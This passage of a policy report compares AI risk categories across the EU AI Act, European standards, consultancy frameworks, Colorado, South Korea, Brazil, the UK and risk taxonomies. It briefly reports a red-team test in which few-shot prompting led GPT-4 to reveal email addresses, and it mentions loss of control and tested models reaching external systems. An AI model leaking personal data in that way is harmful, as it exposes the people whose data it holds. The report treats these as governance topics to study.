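| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI itself | The organisation and other victims |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets | Rights holders, and companies they sue |
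| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children or of adults without their consent | People shown in the images |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults in data or software from suppliers | The organisation and its customers |

The organisation itself bears much of the direct harm in only two or three of the twelve categories. The rest mainly concern harm to others, even though the surrounding process belongs to enterprise risk management. A company can adopt all twelve categories and still rank them by how much each would harm the company.

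### The European replacements

Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, found that the international standards then under consideration partially covered the AI Act's requirements (*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, 2023). They expected new European standards to fill many of the gaps.

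The JRC explained the main problem in its October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. International standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act have to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The gap was widest in risk management, where ISO and IEC had taken "a very different approach in terms of risk objectives and definitions". The JRC was more optimistic about other subjects. It thought a planned international taxonomy of AI transparency could be a solid foundation, and that some existing security controls would also apply to AI.

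The international standards had other shortcomings besides their definition of risk. The JRC pointed out that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage of a harmonised standard. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894 in its present form. The JRC also wanted standards to cover the AI product throughout its life as well as the company behind it, and noted that many existing standards did not cover generative AI.

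The standards' names make some of this hard to see. European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, as the European Commission explains, and they have done so with ISO/IEC 23894. The European version is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, but its "EN" prefix could easily lead a company to think that following it satisfies the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 had a similar problem. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, in which "quality" means compliance with the provider's duties under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose from a list of controls and justify its choice, but Smith explains that a harmonised standard cannot leave such decisions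 to the provider. For companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001, an annex shows how the two standards correspond.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission had asked for the full set of standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, and the European Parliament reported in October 2026 that the other standards were still in development.

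The standard on risk management is one of these, and in May 2026 CEN and CENELEC sent a 71-page draft of it, prEN 18228, to their national members for comment. The draft's scope, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and says the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property counts if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. ISO 31000 appears in a one-page annex.

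In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the planned standard as covering effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". By May, the committee had removed organisations from the scope. If they had remained, the employer could have counted its own legal costs in the same assessment as the applicants' lost interviews.

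The German standards body, DIN (2026), collected comments on the draft until 11 November. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, eight months before the postponed duties begin for recruitment systems and other listed uses. The Commission must also assess the standard and list it in the Official Journal, so companies may have less than eight months to apply it with legal certainty.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, treated general-purpose AI as a separate difficulty, alongside standards for assessing and reducing risk. Standardisation for general-purpose AI has barely begun. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

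### What the consultancies sell

Consultancies' own frameworks mix harm to outsiders with harm to the client. *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence* (Cheatham, Javanmardian and Samandari, 2019), a McKinsey article for executives, listed possible consequences for individuals, organisations and society. Individuals might suffer physical injury, loss of privacy or unfair treatment. Organisations might lose money or reputation, or break the law. The article therefore covered the kind of harm applicants face in the hiring example, but its advice was for employers.

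EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, went further and offered a score. Its Trusted AI platform, also from 2019, combined a system's technical risk, its impact on "stakeholders" and the effectiveness of the client's controls. The stakeholder part included physical, emotional and financial effects on users, but also the client's reputational, regulatory and legal risks. A manager would therefore have to look at the components to tell whether a high score meant that a system was dangerous to the public or that it was likely to damage the client's reputation.

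The other three firms organised their frameworks mainly around desirable qualities of AI. PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit (2019) covered governance, ethics and regulation, explainability, robustness and security, and bias and fairness. KPMG's AI in Control (2019) used integrity, explainability, fairness and resilience. Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework (2020) used fairness, transparency, accountability, robustness, privacy and safety.

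Some of these categories, including governance, the effectiveness of controls, and damage to reputation, clearly belong to enterprise risk management. Privacy and fairness have older roots in data-protection and anti-discrimination law. Computer scientists studied explainability and robustness before these terms appeared in public guidelines. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI included nearly all these qualities among the seven requirements of its April 2019 ethics guidelines, which Irigoyen and colleagues summarise.

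Deloitte's six dimensions, published sixteen months later, overlap with five of the seven. The guidelines' other two requirements, human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment, have no dimension of their own. An individual client usually has little to gain from the second. The overlap does not show that Deloitte copied the guidelines, because the terms were already common among researchers and KPMG announced its framework before the final guidelines appeared.

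Evidence that clients adopted these frameworks is scarce. The city of Amsterdam tested KPMG's AI in Control on software that sorts residents' reports of problems such as litter in the street, but this was a trial, and by a public authority rather than a company. Companies seldom publish which consultancy's framework they follow, and consultancies have commercial reasons to publicise their successes. Surveys of whether companies manage AI risks do not settle the matter either, because a company that does may be using the NIST framework or one of its own.

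A newer commercial taxonomy documents its borrowings much better. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the scheme of Eticas, an AI auditing company much smaller than the Big Four. The scheme has 70 subcategories in ten groups, with links to 18 outside frameworks, including the AI Act and NIST's generative AI profile. For example, it matches leaks of personal data to entries in seven of these frameworks, so an audit of that one risk can provide evidence for several sets of rules.

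Eticas demonstrates the scoring with published test results for an old version of GPT-4. The testers gave the model email addresses and tried to make it reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked. After they showed it one example of a model giving an address away, it revealed addresses in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

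This "severity" measures how often the model fails under test. It does not depend on how many people use the model or what happens to someone whose address leaks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues adjust it for the type of leak. The top severity requires a 60% failure rate if a user supplied the data, but only 30% if the model memorised the data during training, because the people concerned may not know that the model has their data. They also accept that a single leak in a regulated setting may justify a higher severity, whatever the rate.

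Eticas publishes its categories but keeps most of its scoring thresholds private. Clients can find a list of risks for free in a statute or a public framework, but they may pay an auditor to turn it into tests and grades.

On the available evidence, categories flow mainly from law, public guidelines and standards into consultancy products. Consultants could still influence the rules through the standards committees, where many of them sit as experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European AI committee. Membership alone does not show who wrote which clause, and a committee devoted to the interests of consultancies' clients would be unlikely to have removed organisations from the scope of the risk standard.

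### Can a right have a risk score?

Defining risk as risk to the public instead of the company still leaves open how to measure harm to a right. Risk regulation favours harms that officials can count, and Kaminski warns that it also tends to overlook marginalised people. This can happen in the hiring example, where the 20 jobs that the women missed went to other applicants. If a job is worth about the same to everyone, the gains and losses roughly cancel out, and the total does not show the discrimination. The discrimination is wrong because of the reason the women were rejected, which no sum of gains and losses includes.

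Some sociologists of risk have the more basic objection that measuring a risk to rights usually involves judging whether it is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear power have traditionally tried to keep these tasks separate, with experts estimating how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do, and politicians deciding whether to accept that risk. This separation was never perfect, but it is much harder to make for rights. A doctor can establish that an arm is broken without asking whether the accident was justified, but a court usually cannot establish that someone has violated a right without asking what the measure was for, whether a milder one would have worked, and whether the burden was out of proportion.

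This difficulty arises in the AI Act's procedure for extending its high-risk list. The Commission can add a use only if its risk is at least equivalent to that of a use already on the list. The Act gives factors to consider but no common unit for comparing, say, an unfair exam mark with a wrongful refusal of asylum, so the Commission has to decide which matters more. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can "cloak what are really policy decisions as technical decisions".

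Technical committees may end up making some of these decisions. Ho-Dac's *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) criticised the draft Act and the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies for linking standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two relate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the Act nor its technical standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions involved. The public also has trouble following the committees' work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

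Defenders of risk regulation can reply that authorities have to set priorities. An agency with ten inspectors and a thousand products has to inspect some products first, and it is better to start with those that may seriously harm many people than with those that have the loudest critics. Kaminski identifies a British model of risk regulation that uses risk to allocate staff and enforcement in this way. A low rank need not imply that a violation is acceptable. Rights law also recognizes degrees of severity, since courts consider how serious an interference with a right is.

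*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* makes a more ambitious defence, proposing to match a provider's duties to the severity and uncertainty of the risks, with the protection of fundamental rights as one of the measures. It draws on the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the operator of a chemical plant has to keep making the plant safer until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

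The principle is harder to apply to the recruitment chatbot. Its provider might argue that removing the last of the bias would be too expensive, but under EU law cost alone does not justify discrimination. The principle could still help decide, for example, how much testing a provider must do before release, since more testing always finds a few more faults and nobody has a right to a particular number of tests.

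Ranking is therefore easier to defend when an authority uses it to decide where to look than when a provider uses it to decide how much interference with a right is acceptable. The Act requires both kinds of judgement. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft European standard requires them to set objective criteria for that judgement but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its annex on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights is informative, meaning that it adds no requirements.

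Anti-discrimination law applies whatever criteria the recruitment chatbot's provider chooses. A court could find that the chatbot discriminated unlawfully even if the provider had followed the standard and judged the remaining risk acceptable. For such cases, the Act allows national authorities to demand changes to a high-risk system that meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk to fundamental rights.

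## How far did the categories spread to other jurisdictions?

The definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which comes largely from an international recommendation, has spread further than the Act's risk tiers. Colorado, South Korea and Brazil drafted categories similar to "high-risk", but only Colorado's 2024 AI Act clearly copied EU wording. Colorado replaced that act in 2026, before enforcing it. The United Kingdom decided against fixed risk categories in 2023 and still has none.

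### Four families of definitions

In a handbook for legislative staff from Aspen Digital, part of a US policy institute, Adams and colleagues trace nearly every legal definition of AI to one of four texts:

- The US defence authorisation act of August 2018 defines "artificial intelligence" in five alternative ways, including any system that learns from data and any system "designed to think or act like a human".
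- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defined an "AI system" in May 2019 by its outputs, such as predictions and decisions.
- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 that never passed, used "automated decision system" for any computation that makes or supports a decision affecting consumers, with or without AI.
- The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI by the range of tasks it can perform.

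Legislative staff often reuse whole definitions and, according to the handbook's interviews, also edit or combine them, even for laws with very different aims. A broad definition often depends on companion terms, such as "consequential decision", to limit a law's scope, and staff could leave these out when they copy the definition. The handbook's introduction does not give the number of interviews, so the interviews are better evidence that reuse happens than of how often.

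The defence definition is broad, which helped the Pentagon coordinate many projects and justify its spending on them. Reusing it in a regulation could put duties on ordinary software. Congress adopted a version of the OECD definition for the whole federal government in a 2020 act, but a 2022 statute and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum still referred to the defence definition.

### The OECD definition, clause by clause

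The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act. All the versions below begin with a "machine-based system".

| Clause | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Colorado, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as OECD 2023 | "any explicit or implicit objective" |
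| Inference | None | The system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | Same, slightly reworded |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Same as OECD 2023 | Same four, in alphabetical order |
| Effect | On "real or virtual environments" | On "physical or virtual environments" | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness | "varying levels of autonomy" and possible adaptiveness | None |

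This wording was copied in both directions. The European Commission's 2021 bill used the OECD's 2019 phrase about human-defined objectives and listed "content" among the outputs. The OECD added "content" to its own definition in 2023 and may have taken the word from the bill. The final Act then adopted most of the OECD's new text. The Aspen handbook lists the AI Act among the users of the 2019 definition, which fits the 2021 bill better than the final Act.

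Colorado's definition of an AI system is harder to trace. It could have come from either the OECD's definition or the AI Act's, because those two differ mainly in the clause on autonomy, which Colorado left out.

The same wording can still cover different systems in different jurisdictions. A recital of the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as an employer's program that rejects every applicant without a degree because a manager wrote that rule into it. Colorado's act had no such passage, and Rumman Chowdhury, a contributor to the handbook, reads its definition as covering rule-based systems. Margaret Mitchell, another contributor, argues that such systems cannot be said to "infer" anything, while a traditional weather forecast, which few people call AI, fits the OECD's wording.

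### What Colorado copied from the EU

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act on 17 May 2024, four days before the EU's Council gave the European act its final approval. The EU text was already public, and Colorado's exemptions match it closely. *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a copy of the Colorado act marked with proposed changes by the software association BSA, shows these exemptions. A system was not high-risk if its purpose was to "perform a narrow procedural task". Nor was it high-risk if its purpose was to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", provided that it did not replace or influence a finished human assessment without "sufficient human review". The EU act's version of this second exemption has "proper" instead of "sufficient" but is otherwise almost identical, so the two are very unlikely to have been drafted independently.

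The first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) borrowed more from the AI Act. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, as the Act does. The requirement was odd in a consumer bill about discrimination, and the legislature removed it. The wording may have reached Colorado indirectly, since legislators in Connecticut were working on a very similar bill that spring.

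Colorado changed which areas the category covered. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) summarises the EU's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Colorado's list of consequential decisions also had eight entries: education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It left out police and border control, where people are not consumers.

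Another difference is that the EU classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider intended, whereas in Colorado a system became high-risk when someone used it to make a consequential decision, or as a substantial factor in one. An employer that ranked CVs with an ordinary chatbot would therefore have been using a high-risk system, whatever the chatbot's developer intended. BSA wanted to limit the category to systems that developers had specifically designed or modified for such decisions, which would have brought Colorado closer to the EU.

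The EU places most high-risk duties on providers, while Colorado divided them between developers and "deployers", the businesses that use the systems. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees had lighter duties.

### How Colorado dropped the category

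The 2024 act was due to apply in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general said he would not enforce the 2024 act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

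The Colorado General Assembly's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". It has no "high-risk" category and does not define AI. Colorado thus replaced an OECD-style definition of AI with the kind used for automated decision systems. The list of covered decisions is nearly the same as in the earlier statute, but omits legal services.

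The law would still cover the recruitment chatbot from earlier sections if its scores affected who got an interview. The employer would have to tell applicants about it, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". But neither the employer nor the developer would have to assess the chatbot's impact in advance. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and courts divide liability between the employer and developer according to fault. The legislature expected the attorney general's department to need only 0.4 of an extra full-time post.

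The new wording can be traced to a framework that a task force convened by the governor published before the bill passed. That framework (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026) defined "covered ADMT" in the same words as the statute. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Committee Unanimously Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the bill enacted many of the group's recommendations. Some EU phrasing survived the rewrite, including the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks".

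Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own act as one sign of them. That agreement was reached in May 2026, when the task force had already been meeting for months, so it could not have prompted the task force. The European Commission's proposal for a delay, public since November 2025, could have encouraged critics of the Colorado act, but industry opposition and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws are better explanations.

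### Legal credit for following the NIST framework

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave two legal uses to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. First, a deployer's risk management programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Second, a company sued by the attorney general had a defence if it proved that it had found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework of similar strictness.

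Compliance with the NIST framework is hard to define because each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The employer in the previous section, which measured its chatbot's bias and accepted it, could argue that it had followed the framework. It would still have lost the defence because it had not corrected the violation. Colorado therefore used NIST's process without leaving the final judgement to the company.

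The credit also tied state law to federal politics. Colorado referred to the "latest version" of the framework, so NIST could have changed the conditions of the defence without a vote by the state legislature. Mok notes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* that President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A defence in a discrimination case could have depended on a document that the federal government was revising for different reasons.

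Colorado's new law gives companies no credit for following NIST or ISO. It no longer requires a risk management programme, so there was less reason to offer that credit. Texas still offers a similar defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026 and cites NIST's generative AI profile. Montana requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the NIST framework in their risk policies. The framework is still voluntary for companies in most states, but a company with customers in Texas now has a legal reason to follow it and keep proof that it does.

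### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact AI" category covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, health care, hiring and loans. Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The table uses the Senate's version.

| Law or bill | What triggers the category | Who bears the duties | Link to the EU text |
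|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended use on a legal list, or a safety part of a regulated product | Mostly providers | |
| Colorado, 2024 | Use as a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Developers and deployers | Copied wording |
| Colorado, 2026 | Material influence on a consequential decision | Developers and deployers | A few surviving phrases |
| South Korea | Use in a listed area, with a possible significant effect | Businesses that develop AI or offer products based on it | Resemblance |
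| Brazil, Senate version | Use on a legal list | Developers, distributors and deployers | Strong resemblance, and drafters who had studied the EU bill |

South Korea's list overlaps with the EU's, but its law bans no practices. Businesses have to check whether their system is high-impact and may ask the science ministry to confirm it. If it is, they must manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. An employer that merely buys a recruitment tool seems to count as a user, so the duties fall on the seller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU's maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

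The South Korean government also set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for additional safety duties. President Biden's 2023 order and California's law use the same figure, which is ten times the EU's. If the drafters borrowed the number, they probably took it from the United States.

An expert commission was a documented route for the categories into Brazil. The Senate appointed the commission, a panel of jurists, in 2022, and the panel's report of more than 900 pages examined foreign rules, including the EU bill. The Senate's president introduced the panel's draft in 2023. Like the EU, Brazil combined a list of bans with a list of high-risk uses, but it also gave people affected by high-risk systems the right to receive an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it. Shortly before the vote, senators removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list.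 The EU's list does not include them either, but its platform law covers them.

### Why the United Kingdom declined

The British government's White Paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, rejected risk levels for whole sectors or technologies. It argued that critical infrastructure, for example, includes both dangerous uses of AI and harmless ones, such as looking for scratches on machinery. It gave existing regulators five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest decisions. The White Paper deliberately avoided a fixed definition of AI and described it by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, although the Aspen handbook counts it among the users of the OECD's 2019 definition.

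Under this approach, the recruitment chatbot has no risk tier. The data-protection regulator can examine how it uses applicants' information, and rejected applicants can sue under equality law. This avoids the EU's problem of classifying harmless systems as high-risk, but ranking applicants does not by itself make a check mandatory before the chatbot's release.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, which would have created a regulatory category based on capability. The UK still has no general AI statute. In 2025 Parliament loosened the rules on fully automated decisions but kept people's right to human intervention when a decision significantly affects them.

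### Market power or shared templates?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules beyond its borders. Companies that want access to the EU's large market may follow its rules everywhere to avoid making separate products, and other governments may copy those rules. The EU's 2016 data-protection regulation is a standard example.

Crum doubts that the AI Act will have the same effect. Companies can adapt AI products to different markets more easily than they can divide a social network or global data flows. The Act also leaves many of its standards to be written later, which makes it hard to copy. He thinks the situation better fits the theory of "experimentalist governance," in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Mok adds that many governments now want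 their own language models, trained on their own languages and cultures, and that this weakens the influence of European rules.

Crum's point about separate products works better for applications than for large models. A recruitment company can sell a European version with extra documents and controls, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions on training a model will not want to train another for Europe. It may still withhold the model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama that could process images.

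The habit of reusing definitions that Adams and colleagues describe is a simpler explanation for the copied wording in Colorado than the EU's market power. Colorado's drafters needed exemptions, and the EU had just published some. Market power is a poor explanation because the AI Act offers no reward comparable to the one in the EU's data-protection law. Under that law, a country with equivalent rules can receive personal data from Europe more freely, so its government has a reason to copy them. A similar AI statute in Colorado does not make it easier for a Denver company to sell its software in Paris. The UK, which trades far more with the EU than Colorado does, copied none of the tiers.

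The EU's older data-protection regulation may have been one influence on Colorado's 2024 act. The act defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect". The regulation's article on automated decisions has nearly the same phrase, and Colorado had already adopted a version of it in its own privacy law.

The experimentalist explanation fits the selective borrowing, but governments have had few results to learn from. The EU has not yet applied its high-risk duties, and Colorado never enforced its own. Both retreated in 2026 in response to late standards, lawsuits and political pressure, without evidence of how the high-risk category worked in practice. South Korea may be the first to produce such evidence, though it will be limited while the government refrains from imposing fines.

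## Which harms did the categories leave out, and what followed?

The AI Act covers some harms less well than the literature on AI risk does, and the gaps have different causes. Early taxonomies mostly left out harm from AI agents that interact with one another, so legislators had little to borrow. Many taxonomies listed false output, but the Act treats it mainly as a question of accuracy. Legislators deliberately exempted research and testing before release. In 2026, models being tested gained access to external computer systems, and the European Commission must now determine how far that exemption extends.

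### Counting what the taxonomies cover

Slattery and colleagues built their repository by searching academic databases, following references and asking those who had written the taxonomies they found to suggest others. They copied out each risk with its page number and classified it as the source presented it. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) reported 777 risks from 43 taxonomies for the first version, which appeared in August 2024. Three larger versions followed by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest total as 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies. The growth shows how much people have written about AI risk, and many entries describe the same harm in different words.

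By March 2025 the AI Risk Repository held 65 taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues found that a taxonomy mentioned, on average, 8 of their 24 subdomains of risk, and that the broadest mentioned 19. A drafter who relied on one typical taxonomy would have missed two-thirds of the subdomains.

A related project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), examines laws and policies instead of taxonomies. The researchers worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps an archive of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts. According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they covered. An April 2026 update raised the number to over 1,000.

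The table compares the two projects. The model rated "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but the table leaves it out because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model did not understand that category well enough.

| Subdomain | Share of 65 taxonomies that mention it | Coverage in about 1,000 governance documents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 59% | Among the five most covered |
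| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Among the five most covered |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 37% | Among the five most covered |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | Among the five most covered |
| Concentration of power | 41% | Among the five least covered |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Among the five least covered |
| Devaluation of human work and culture | 35% | Among the five least covered |
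| Interaction of several AI agents | 5% | Among the five least covered |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% | Among the five least covered |

Taxonomies mention concentration of power more often than lack of transparency, but governance documents do the reverse, which neglect by the taxonomies cannot explain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how easily a risk fits existing regulatory concepts. Many countries already have privacy laws and regulators, for example, while no agency is responsible for the value of human art. The taxonomies themselves, however, contain little about interacting agents and AI welfare.

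These rankings are rough. Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. When a text used governance language, the model also tended to identify coverage that was not there, so its high scores are less reliable than its low ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still doing a systematic validation.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* identified 314 categories of risk in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. Its researchers read the policies line by line, without using language models. Most company policies dealt with attacks on computer systems, but only 6 of 13 sets explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

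The choice of documents limits what this result can show. The company texts were mostly rules for customers, such as bans on writing malware, so they were unlikely to mention accidents in a company's own laboratory. The researchers deliberately left out responsible scaling policies, which do deal with dangerous models before release, and documents that only describe general problems such as hallucination. A longer list is also not always better. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* points out that some categories required by Chinese regulators, such as "undermining national unity", amount to censorship.

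### Why a missing entry proves little

A law can cover a harm without naming it, as Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) show for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 (31%) dealt directly with a source of risk specific to AI, while 40 prescribed procedures and 20 prescribed documents. From the text, the researchers derived 40 sources of risk, including wrongly labelled data, deliberate tampering with training data, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

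This list can be used to test existing taxonomies against the Act, but Schnitzer and colleagues left that comparison to future work. They also stress that their list is a minimum. None of the 18 requirements they found in Article 9, on risk management, names a source of risk specific to AI. But Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks their systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, even if no other article mentions them.

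Suppose the recruitment chatbot from earlier sections was trained on CVs that people wrote themselves, and applicants then start using AI to write theirs. The chatbot may become less accurate because the new CVs differ from its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit requirement on distribution shift, but because it is well known, the provider would have to deal with it under Article 9.

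Whether a subject counts as missing can also depend on wording. Schnitzer and colleagues say the explicit requirements also fail to address explainability, yet their own list includes AI output that people cannot interpret. The study's raters all worked at the same institution and agreed least often on which requirements concerned AI-specific risks. The study also left out the Act's bans and its chapter on general-purpose models.

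A general duty is still weaker than a specific one. The chatbot's provider could argue that nobody had foreseen a particular failure, and an inspector would have no named item to check. Leaving a harm off the list therefore affects how well authorities can enforce the law more than whether the law applies.

### How "structural" risk faded

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (February 2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse was incomplete. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example to make a fake video of a politician. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added "structure" for the conditions that push people towards dangerous choices.

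Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found it had detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared too much braking would make the car look worse than its rivals. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

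Structural harm can occur even when every system works and nobody misuses one. If AI helped one country track another's nuclear submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so might attack first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mentioned monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy.

The three categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* look much like theirs:

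| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Examples in statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | California's rules on help with weapons; some of the AI Act's bans |
| Accidents | Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control | The AI Act's duties on accuracy and robustness |
| Structure | Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy | No general category |

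Allan Dafoe informally reviewed the 2026 report, which may explain the resemblance. But a reviewer does not choose the categories, and the distinction between misuse and accidents was already common in 2019.

The report's third category is much narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. It has no heading for nuclear crises or for pressure on companies to release unsafe products. According to a footnote, the previous year's report also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The new report deliberately left those subjects to others when it narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel. A legislator who took the report for a complete list would therefore miss these harms.

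Statutes leave out most structural risks because a law needs someone to carry out the duties it imposes. A provider can test its own model for bias, but no single company can measure or prevent an arms race. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident, which excludes a slow loss of jobs. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the submarine example is outside its scope however it defines risk.

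The categories also overlap. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and a prosecutor might also have called the engineers' decision reckless. A forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, later tried to make the structural category clearer. Overlap is a serious problem in a statute that attaches different duties to each category, though it does little harm in an essay that suggests what readers should think about.

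The idea of structural risk still appears in taxonomies. A framework published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative added to its repository, sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Laws can also reduce structural risk without naming it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended rules and liability that apply to every competitor, because these reduce the advantage of being careless. Anthropic made the kind of decision they had in mind when it withdrew its promise to pause and cited its competitors as justification.

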